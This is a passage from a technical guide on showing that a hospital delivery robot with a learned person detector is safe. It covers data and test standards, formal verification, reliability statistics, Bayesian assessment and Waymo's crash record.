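At these rates, about 32 of the fleet's 200 misses each year would be people on the floor. The scanner is also least reliable for these people, because its beam may pass over an outstretched arm. If it failed to stop the robot for two of the 32, that would be 1 per cent of all dangerous motions, the same shared blind spot that put the fleet at eleven times its target. The maker should therefore apply the 99.5 per cent limit to each group separately. Twenty encounters are far too few to show that a group meets the limit, so the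 maker will have to stage many more.

Real detectors show similar gaps. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

More data doesn't always close such a gap. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, tested models for guiding automated vehicles on a recording of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven into her. After developers trained them on many more pictures of wheelchair users, the new models produced the same result with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchair users move forwards. This anecdote is about early systems, but it explains why the hospital's requirement includes the words "in any direction".

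### The data

Under AMLAS, developers must write requirements for the data as well as the network, and check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevance depends on details such as camera height. A patient on the floor looks quite different in an image from a robot's camera, assumed here to be 60 cm above the floor, than in a photograph taken by a standing adult.

Accuracy depends largely on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled eye scans. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. Bad labels can also hide mistakes. If the people labelling the hospital's pictures mistake a patient under a blanket for laundry, the network will learn the error and the test will count it as correct.

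Balance is easy to get wrong because a large data set can still contain few people of a certain kind. DeepMind reported impressive results for its model for predicting acute kidney injury, but 93.6 per cent of the patients in the data were men.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to show. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, but they expect developers to find the gaps and explain why they don't matter.

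EASA takes a similar approach in its March 2024 guidance. An applicant can divide the operational design domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the examples in each. Tests of the finished network should cover every pair of conditions. Suppose the maker of the hospital's equipment varies the type of person (4 kinds), covering (3), floor colour (6), lighting (5) and distance (4). There are 1,440 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair but still omit the case that matters most. One scene might have a patient under a pale blanket on a dark floor, another an uncovered patient on a pale floor, and a third a child under a pale blanket on a pale floor. Together they include every pair of patient, pale blanket and pale floor, but no scene has all three. The maker has to add that scene because the hazard analysis identified it.

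EASA also expects the data to be representative, meaning that conditions appear about as often as they will in service. This conflicts with testing rare dangers thoroughly. Only one in 500 of the hospital's encounters involves a person on the floor, so a representative set contains very few such encounters. The maker can add hundreds of staged examples, but then has to weight the results by how common each group is in service before estimating the number of misses to expect there.

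EASA's two-year MLEAP research project tested methods for checking the completeness and representativeness of data sets. One measures how similar the samples in two data sets are, and another searches for regions so varied that the data probably don't cover them. According to EASA, these checks still need extensive expert judgement in most cases.

### Training, and a test the developers haven't seen

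Developers usually train many candidate networks and choose among them, and AMLAS requires a log of those choices. One of the most important is the threshold at which the network reports a person. With a lower threshold, the network detects more people, but the robot also stops more often for reflections.

Developers can test candidate networks on their own data as often as they like, but the final verification needs data they have never seen. AMLAS has other people collect this data, and they try to make the network fail on realistic, difficult cases. If the developers saw those cases, they could fix each failure without fixing the general weakness behind it. EASA warns that if developers change the data or the training after a failed test, they may need a completely new test set.

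The maker of the hospital's equipment should test the network on whole wards, and the people in them, that were kept out of the training data. Separating the training and test files isn't enough, because two pictures taken a second apart in the same corridor are different files but nearly the same image, so a network trained on one is hardly tested by the other.

A good result on unseen pictures suggests that the network generalises, meaning that it has learned something that holds beyond its training examples. EASA wants applicants to put a number on this by giving an upper bound on the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in service. One classical bound is:

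gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the network could fit. If d is one million, which is modest for a vision network, δ is 1 per cent, and the maker has ten million pictures, the formula guarantees only that the error rate in service will be less than 55 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing that gap to one percentage point would take about 120 billion pictures.

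EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and suggests instead using bounds based on a large test set, which don't depend on the network's complexity. Both kinds assume that pictures in service come from the same source as those in the data, so neither holds if the hospital changes its blankets.

### Three methods without a pass mark

Carmakers have their own method, ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024. For learned components, it extends ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. It also gives each data set its own life cycle, in which developers write requirements for the data, analyse how gaps in it could lead to harm, and verify and maintain it.

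| | AMLAS | EASA | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Check each way the inputs can vary; justify the gaps | Check against the operational design domain; test every pair of conditions | Derive data requirements from safety requirements; analyse the effect of gaps |
| Generalisation | Test on data hidden from developers | Also give a numerical bound and check it on the test data | Test on independent data and argue that the result holds in service |
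| Robustness | Set requirements for changed surroundings and sensor faults | Test small disturbances, harsh conditions, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks | Test foreseeable variations and known weaknesses |
| Pass mark | None | Set by the applicant | Set by the developer |

None of the three sets a numerical limit that every network must meet. That is reasonable, because the right limit depends on the machine. For example, a robot with a laser scanner can tolerate a worse network than one without. But a maker that chooses its own limit after seeing the results can always pass. The hospital should require the maker to write down the limit for each group, and the reasoning behind it, before testing starts.

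EASA compensates for the missing numbers by restricting what it accepts. Its 2024 guidance initially excludes learned components from the two most critical levels of aircraft software, and it doesn't accept systems that keep learning in service. The guidance covers only AI that assists people or works under their oversight, though EASA's proposed update of June 2026 would extend it to more independent systems. The aviation industry's standard for machine learning, ED-324, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG 114* gives a target date of 31 December 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools applicants should use to meet EASA's objectives.

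### What a proof can cover

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a property for every input in a given range. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advice was so large that researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance to the other aircraft and the two aircraft's directions and speeds, and outputs advice on whether and how sharply to turn.

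In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, including that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A prover can check this because "near" and "from the left" can be written as ranges of the network's numerical inputs. Nobody can define "a patient on the floor" that way in the pixels of a camera image.

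Researchers who verify vision networks usually prove narrow properties, such as that a small change to every pixel in one picture will not alter the network's answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof is little help in predicting how the network will behave in rain. EASA also considers formal methods promising but limited, for now, to checks around individual inputs. Even these proofs can fail in practice, because they may not account for how computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this to find pictures that fooled networks a verifier had passed.

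Formal verification is still useful for small networks with meaningful inputs. If the robot's maker used such a network to choose a speed from the scanner's distance readings, a prover could check that it never chose a speed above 1 m/s when somebody was 1.9 m away. For larger systems, engineers combine proofs with other evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes. Its developers verified parts of the whole control loop and the networks that interpret the sonar images, and added simulation and monitoring during operation.

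### Noticing what is unfamiliar

A network can also run alongside a detector that raises an alarm when a picture is unlike the training data. EASA requires applicants to consider using this kind of detection, and *CoDANN II*, a report by Daedalean and EASA, examines it for a system that spots other aircraft. Developers test a detector on familiar pictures, which it should accept, and on unfamiliar ones, which it should reject.

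A detector of unfamiliar pictures can do well in tests and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the robot takes ten pictures a second, one picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of ordinary pictures. It will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. The maker can have the robot slow down only after several alarms in a row, which removes brief false alarms but not lasting ones, such as those caused by a new poster on the wall.

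A more serious problem is that the detector flags unfamiliar pictures, which aren't always the ones the network misreads. The network may read a new poster correctly, but a patient under a pale blanket may look so much like ordinary floor that neither the network nor the detector registers anything unusual. Evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar pictures doesn't show that it will catch that mistake.

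### Checks in the robot and in simulation

A network that passes its tests on a developer's computer may behave differently in the machine. Engineers often compress it to run on a smaller chip, so EASA requires them to repeat the tests on the final version and explain any differences. AMLAS requires a log of the errors developers expect the network to make, and evidence that the rest of the system can handle them.

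A system can reduce errors by combining results from several pictures. AMLAS gives the example of a pedestrian detector that can't reach its required accuracy of 80 per cent on every picture, so the system uses the majority result from several successive pictures. If a detector were right on 80 per cent of pictures and its errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help with a patient whom the network misses every time, so the maker has to measure detection over whole encounters in the robot itself.

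Many of those encounters are too dangerous or too rare to stage with real people, so developers simulate them. Simulators often poorly reproduce reflections, sensor noise and worn surfaces, the conditions that mislead a robot. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require evidence that a simulator represents the real surroundings well enough. The maker can get some of this evidence by staging the same scenes in the simulator and in the real corridor, using mannequins in the corridor.

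Comparing average success rates isn't enough, because the robot can fail equally often in simulation and in reality but in different scenes. If it fails in 12 of 300 real scenes and in 12 of their 300 simulated copies, both success rates are 96 per cent. But if only three scenes produce failures in both, the simulator has missed nine of the 12 real failures. The maker could use the simulator to look for new problems, but not to show that the robot is safe near glass doors if the simulator was wrong there.

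In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind used a video-generating model as the simulator and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot-control model on five tasks. The simulator could predict which versions would do better. That helps a developer choose between versions, but the hospital can't work out from a ranking how often the robot will make a dangerous motion.

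### One model from camera to motion

The hospital's robot has one network that detects people and a separate planner that decides how to respond, so a tester can check the detections on their own. Some newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction directly into movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is one example. Some developers of automated cars also train a single model to turn camera images into a driving path. Such a model may handle unusual scenes better because it was trained on far more varied data, and it doesn't lose information between separate parts.

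Evidence about a learned component is harder to gather when the component has no output that means "person". The tester can then only watch how the robot moves. If the robot steers round a patient on the floor, it may have recognised the patient, or it may have been following the wall. Success with the patient in one position is therefore weaker evidence that the robot will succeed with the patient in another.

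Stored pictures are also less useful for testing, since each movement changes what the camera sees next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misunderstood instruction, a mistake in one step and a gradual drift off course can build up over a long task. The instruction is another input that can vary without limit. Data requirements are difficult to apply too, because developers often start from a model that others trained on huge amounts of internet material. They may not know what that material contains, or whether it includes their test pictures.

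A high benchmark score can be very misleading for these models. Many developers use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions to move household objects. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues changed the camera position, lighting, starting position and other conditions. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. Changes in wording had fairly little effect, but further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction.

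Zhou, Xu and colleagues found an even larger drop in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025). Models that scored above 90 per cent on the standard test fell to zero when the researchers changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings. Some kept making the same grasping motion after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. The tests measured whether an arm completed its task, not whether it hurt anyone. A robot that fails by standing still is harmless, but one that repeats a memorised movement whatever is in front of it is dangerous near people.

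Zhang and colleagues measured unsafe behaviour directly in *SafeVLA* (2025). They trained a model to respect safety limits and tested it on simulated household tasks. Its total penalty for safety violations was about 84 per cent lower than that of the best earlier method, and its success rate was slightly higher. That is a large improvement, but about a sixth of the penalty remains, and the hospital would need to know how many of the remaining violations involved people.

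Developers sometimes offer the model's explanations as evidence. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes its reasoning along with its planned path. Further training made the reasoning and the path 37 per cent more consistent, so the two evidently don't always match. A robot could likewise write that a patient is lying ahead and still drive forwards.

The aviation method doesn't yet cover such models. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's 2025 proposal for detailed rules leaves hybrid and generative AI for later. AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Its hidden tests and separate limits for each group still make sense, however, when the tester scores movements instead of reports.

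If the maker offers the hospital a robot of this kind, the managers can make it easier to test by restricting its inputs. Staff could choose a destination from a fixed list instead of typing instructions, which removes most of the variation in language. The maker would then run the robot past adults, children, wheelchair users and people on the floor, changing the camera angle, lighting and starting position each time, and count how often the scanner had to stop it. The maker would also have to repeat the tests with mannequins, recording the scanner's brake commands without applying them, to find out what the model would have done on its own.

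## Working out what testing and experience can prove

The hospital's calculations assume failure rates that nobody has yet measured in service. The target allows one serious injury per million robot-hours, and the two-layer design meets it only if the planner and the scanner fail as rarely as assumed. The managers could ask the maker to run the robots and count the failures, but the rarer a failure is supposed to be, the longer that takes.

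### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing in every hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − p, so its chance of getting through n hours is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is almost exactly e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and t is the running time.

A tester wants a run so long that a machine with an unacceptable rate would probably fail during it. The usual standard is that such a machine would get through at most one time in twenty:

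e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails less than once per 1,000 hours, the tester needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. The 95 per cent describes how demanding the test is. It isn't the probability that the machine meets the limit, because that probability also depends on how reliable the machine was likely to be before the test.

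Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The longest record at the time was about 1.3 million miles, according to Automotive Fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

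Testing whether a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers can't avoid this problem for software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, shows that running many copies at once doesn't help enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before one failed.

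Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, programmers cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent by removing a handful of bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again before it fails. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini didn't think the aviation requirement was excessive. If a critical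 system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing somebody will pay for. Other engineers often cite the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they proposed one. For a hospital robot, some of the numbers are easy to test.

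### What the fleet can show, and how soon

The waiting time for each claim follows from the fleet's 200,000 hours a year (all figures assumed).

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean record needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| At most one serious injury per million hours | 3 million hours | 15 years |
| At most 0.1 serious injuries a year among patients, visitors and other staff | 6 million hours | 30 years |
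| Fewer serious injuries than the porters caused | 1.2 million hours | 6 years |
| At most one dangerous motion per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | Under 6 days |
| Scanner fails in at most one of 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 15 years, if nobody stages them |

No hospital will wait 15 years before letting robots deliver lunch. Even if this one did, robots that exactly met the target would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through that period without a serious injury. If they were about ten times safer than the target, the chance would be 74 per cent. A single injury would raise the required record to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly 24 years, though it wouldn't prove that the robots were unsafe.

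Fifteen hospitals using the same robots could collect 3 million hours of operating experience in one year. Pooling those hours would help if the hospitals had similar corridors and patients, but the first patients would still be part of the test.

Dangerous motions are much quicker to measure because the planner makes so many more of them. A clean run of 3,000 hours would support the claim that the planner makes fewer than one dangerous motion per 1,000 hours, but it is unlikely, since a planner with that rate would make about three in that time. The rule also extends to records with failures, so ten dangerous motions in 17,000 hours, about a month's work for the fleet, would support the same claim.

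Counting how often the scanner brakes may overstate how often it needed to, because the planner might have stopped by itself a moment later. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in cars. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

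The scanner's log also leaves out every dangerous motion that the scanner missed. These cases matter most because a cause that makes both layers fail won't appear in either layer's log. The hospital therefore needs a separate record, such as ceiling camera footage that a person reviews. It also needs to run the trial on the wards, where the patients are. The basement would be a safer place to start, but a month there would be weak evidence about the wards.

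### Staging the scanner's emergencies

The scanner has to act only when the planner makes a dangerous motion, and waiting for 3,000 of these in normal operation would take 3 million hours. The maker can stage them instead, by driving a robot at a mannequin with the planner's braking switched off. At one run every five minutes, 3,000 runs take 250 hours.

Butler and Finelli calculated how much this kind of acceleration can help. Suppose a system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, and each test takes a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second, testing takes over a million years. If it receives one a month, testing takes 16 days, because so few inputs arise in ten hours of service. They warned that rarely used systems usually take longer to test, and that someone must also check each answer. A scanner's answers are easy to check because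 testers can see whether the robot hits the mannequin.

The argument then depends on how closely the staged demands resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper states that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and finds no way to use results from one environment to predict results in another.

If the scanner's tests don't resemble real use, they could miss the shared blind spot that would put the fleet at eleven times its target. If the blind spot affects 1 per cent of real dangerous motions, a faithful sample of 3,000 demands would include about 30 such cases, too many collisions to overlook. But if the maker stages every run in clear air with an upright mannequin, the sample includes none of them. The scanner could pass all 3,000 runs, and another 30,000 of the same kind wouldn't reveal the blind spot.

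The maker can base staged demands on real ones. The fleet makes about 200 dangerous motions a year, and the maker could recreate each one from the ceiling recordings, with the same light, floor and posture, and then vary it. Even if the scanner had stopped the robot all 200 times, by the rule of three the year's record would show only that it fails in fewer than 1.5 per cent of real demands, which doesn't rule out the 1 per cent blind spot. To show that shared causes affect fewer than one demand in 10,000, as the design requires, the maker would need about 30,000 demands in realistic proportions. Staging them would take roughly 2,500 hours, and the maker would also need a good argument that the proportions are right.

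Simulation could supply far more demands than a corridor can. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result was correct. For example, a simulator that doesn't model steam can't show how steam affects a laser, no matter how many tests are run.

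Engineers in other industries face the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding what the engineers already know

Bayesian inference lets an assessor use what a maker learned about its robot from careful design and checking before the trial. The assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior), then updates those probabilities as test results arrive. In practice nobody can justify a full prior, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient one. When the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior that no evidence supported.

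Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only a statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the design meets its engineering goal", plus a lower bound on the failure rate of any real machine. Of all the priors that fit these constraints, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After a record with no failures, this worst prior allows only two possibilities, that the machine just meets its goal or that it is just worse than the limit the assessor wants to rule out.

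Suppose the robot's maker designed it to cause one serious injury per 10 million hours, a tenth of the target rate, and the hospital's assessor is 90 per cent confident that it succeeded. The odds that the robots meet the target start at 9 to 1. The fleet then runs for 830,000 hours without a serious injury. The chance of this is 92 per cent if the robots meet the design goal and 44 per cent if they cause injuries at the target rate. The injury-free record is 2.1 times as likely in the first case, so the odds rise to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence. The hospital would wait a little over four years instead of fifteen.

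| Confidence before the trial that the robots meet the goal | Injury-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | None |
| 90% | 830,000 | 4 years |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 16 years |
| 10% | 5.7 million | 29 years |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. RAND calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident that the car was a hundred times safer would need 69 million miles, while one who was only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

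The first row of the table shows why people object to the method. An assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no trial, and one who starts at 90 per cent gets only the last five percentage points from the trial. The dispute is therefore about where the starting figure comes from. Salako and Muhammad describe formal ways of questioning experts about test results, development quality and similar products, but accept that these methods may not lead to a single correct value. If several values are defensible, they recommend repeating the calculation with each.

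A maker's past successes justify only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the chance that the next product will succeed as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), for an observer who knows only that the development method has succeeded all n times it was used. To justify starting at 90 per cent, the robot's maker would need eight previous robots, all proven to have met goals as strict as this robot's. Two would justify 75 per cent, and few makers of learned systems have even that many.

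Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respected thought it infeasible to assign probabilities to design faults, and saw the attempt as a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anybody writes it down, and that without probabilities the two sides can't settle whose practices give better assurance. Their argument is stronger, but only if the assessor publishes the starting figure. An assessor who shows the results for starting figures of 90, 50 and 10 per cent is more honest than one who shows only the result that suits the maker.

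Careless use can also make the method less cautious than its name suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst prior for "the injury rate is below one per million hours" is different from the worst prior for "nobody will get hurt next year", and using one in place of the other gives a result that is too optimistic.

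Vague records can have the same effect. In one example from the 2026 paper, a safety monitor makes a single error after a long clean run. If the log records only that an error occurred, a cautious assessor can regain confidence after enough further success. If the log shows that the error was, say, a missed danger rather than a false alarm, an assessor with the same prior knowledge may be unable to justify any confidence, however long the monitor then runs. The remedy is to record each type of error and gather prior evidence about each separately, so the hospital's logs should distinguish unnecessary stops from missed people.

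After a real failure, a car needs much more driving to show that it is safe, even if its record is otherwise good. For a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with one death on its record would need 3.9 billion miles under the conservative method with 90 per cent prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard prior that treats every rate as equally likely. A death is more surprising when there was a strong belief that the car was excellent, so it weakens that belief more.

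All these calculations also assume that each hour or mile is an independent test. Fifty identical robots that pass the same linen cupboard every morning aren't running fifty independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt this assumption, and finds that confidence can eventually approach certainty when the record contains some failures. A record without failures, by contrast, may only mean that every test was much like the last. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

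Moving a system to a new place adds further doubt. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and its developer wants to move it to a second city. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car needs another 19 million miles without a death there if the assessor is 99 per cent sure the second city is no more dangerous for it, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure. The same problem arises when a hospital relies on another hospital's record, or when a maker updates the robot's software.

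### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo has the largest real-world record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
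|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo had three. Chance can greatly affect a count that small. The standard method for rare events that Waymo uses for its crash rates gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.6 to 8.8 for three crashes. If we treat the human figure as exact, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 per cent. At the rates above, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles and Waymo about seven, so Paddock's 2016 statement that even 10 million miles wouldn't allow statistical conclusions about safety was too pessimistic for ordinary injuries.

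The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo bases this benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Much of the difference between Waymo's 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and its 71 per cent reduction in Phoenix therefore comes from the difference in human crash rates.

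Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by counting only crashes where their car was mostly at fault. Waymo's main comparison avoids this particular problem by counting all injury crashes in which another road user or object touched a moving or stopped Waymo car, excluding cars in valid parking spaces. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

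Reporting differences are harder to remove. Waymo must report even minor contacts to the federal government, but American officials estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers. However, it lists whether a crash caused serious injury as unknown if it can't obtain a police report in time, which may favour Waymo.

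The correction has a greater effect on the company's publicity. On 24 September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between the corrected human estimate and Waymo's own count, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction it would be about 510. There is good evidence of a large benefit, but Waymo presents an estimate as a minimum.

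Another objection is that the cars often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction is nearly the same for airbag deployments as for injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, while some rules now require a comparison with a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A rough comparison is still possible for serious crashes because the gap is so wide. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would still have had about 29, compared with Waymo's three.

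It is still unclear how Waymo's rate of deaths compares with that of human drivers. The mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths and includes them in the serious-injury category. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts make a similar point about catastrophic crashes and add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results also don't cover freeways or snow.

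Some harms don't appear in crash statistics. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. In response to concerns about stopped cars, Waymo says its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits one. But those figures would still leave out a patient who died in a delayed ambulance, because no crash occurred. The record of the hospital's robots could likewise omit harm they caused by blocking a fire exit.

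Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same streets. The company says that these figures don't settle whether a new version is safe enough, and that it decides this beforehand through its safety case.

### Counting events short of an injury

Serious injuries are so rare that developers look for more common events that might predict them. These events are called surrogate measures, and the usual ones are near misses, hard braking and minor contacts.

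Suppose one in 100 contacts between a robot and a person causes a serious injury. The hospital's target then corresponds to one contact per 10,000 hours, and the fleet could test that in about eight weeks by running 30,000 hours without a contact. This is much faster than testing the injury rate directly, but it depends entirely on the assumed ratio. If one in ten contacts seriously injures frail patients, the same number of contacts could cause ten times as many serious injuries.

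Recording how violent each contact was makes the count more informative. Waymo calls the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision one of the most important predictors of injury when two vehicles crash. It estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported crashes, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, which usually means only dents and scratches. But Waymo has no reliable human figure to compare this with, and its estimate leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who are more like the hospital's patients than car passengers are.

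Hard braking is a more doubtful measure because it can mean different things in people and machines. Frequent hard braking may mean that a human driver is looking at the road too late, but in a robot it may mean that the scanner is oversensitive. A robot that never brakes may be failing to detect people on the floor. A manufacturer could therefore reduce hard braking by making the scanner less sensitive, but this could make the robot more dangerous.

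Waymo's figures show how far the ratios can differ. The human benchmark has about seven and a half airbag crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 80 or so airbag crashes would predict ten or eleven serious crashes, but it had three. Using airbag crashes as a surrogate for serious ones therefore overstated the danger. It could understate the danger of a system that has fewer minor bumps and more collisions at full speed.

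Takeovers by safety drivers are an even less reliable surrogate. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers can use the trend in takeovers to plan their testing but shouldn't base safety claims on it. Takeovers could fall because the car has improved, or because the driver has come to trust it and no longer intervenes.

Surrogates such as contacts are more reliable as warnings than as proof of safety. If contacts double in a month, the hospital should find out why, whatever the ratio of contacts to injuries. To use contacts as evidence of safety, it would have to record the robot's speed, where it touched the person and how frail that person was, and check the assumed ratio against the injuries that occur. It should also count contacts separately for each group, for the same reason that the maker should apply the network's detection limit group by group.

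## Writing the argument and having it challenged

The hospital now has a design, a set of detection tests and plans for a trial on the wards. Somebody still has to write down why these justify believing that the robots will hardly ever touch a person they haven't detected. A few sentences were enough for the lift door, but most writers diagram a longer case in one of two notations that make missing steps easier to see.

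### Two ways to draw an argument

Both notations build on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s separated a claim from the data behind it and from the reason for thinking the data supports it. Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that Toulmin's scheme also included rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the writer puts a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and an argument between them. Writers easily leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument about AI and cyberattacks for resting a claim directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

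Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is more widely used, has the same three elements under other names and adds symbols for what a claim depends on.

| Role | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Statement to establish | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| Why the support is enough | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Test, analysis or record | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| Definition or scope | Note on the claim | Context (rounded box) |
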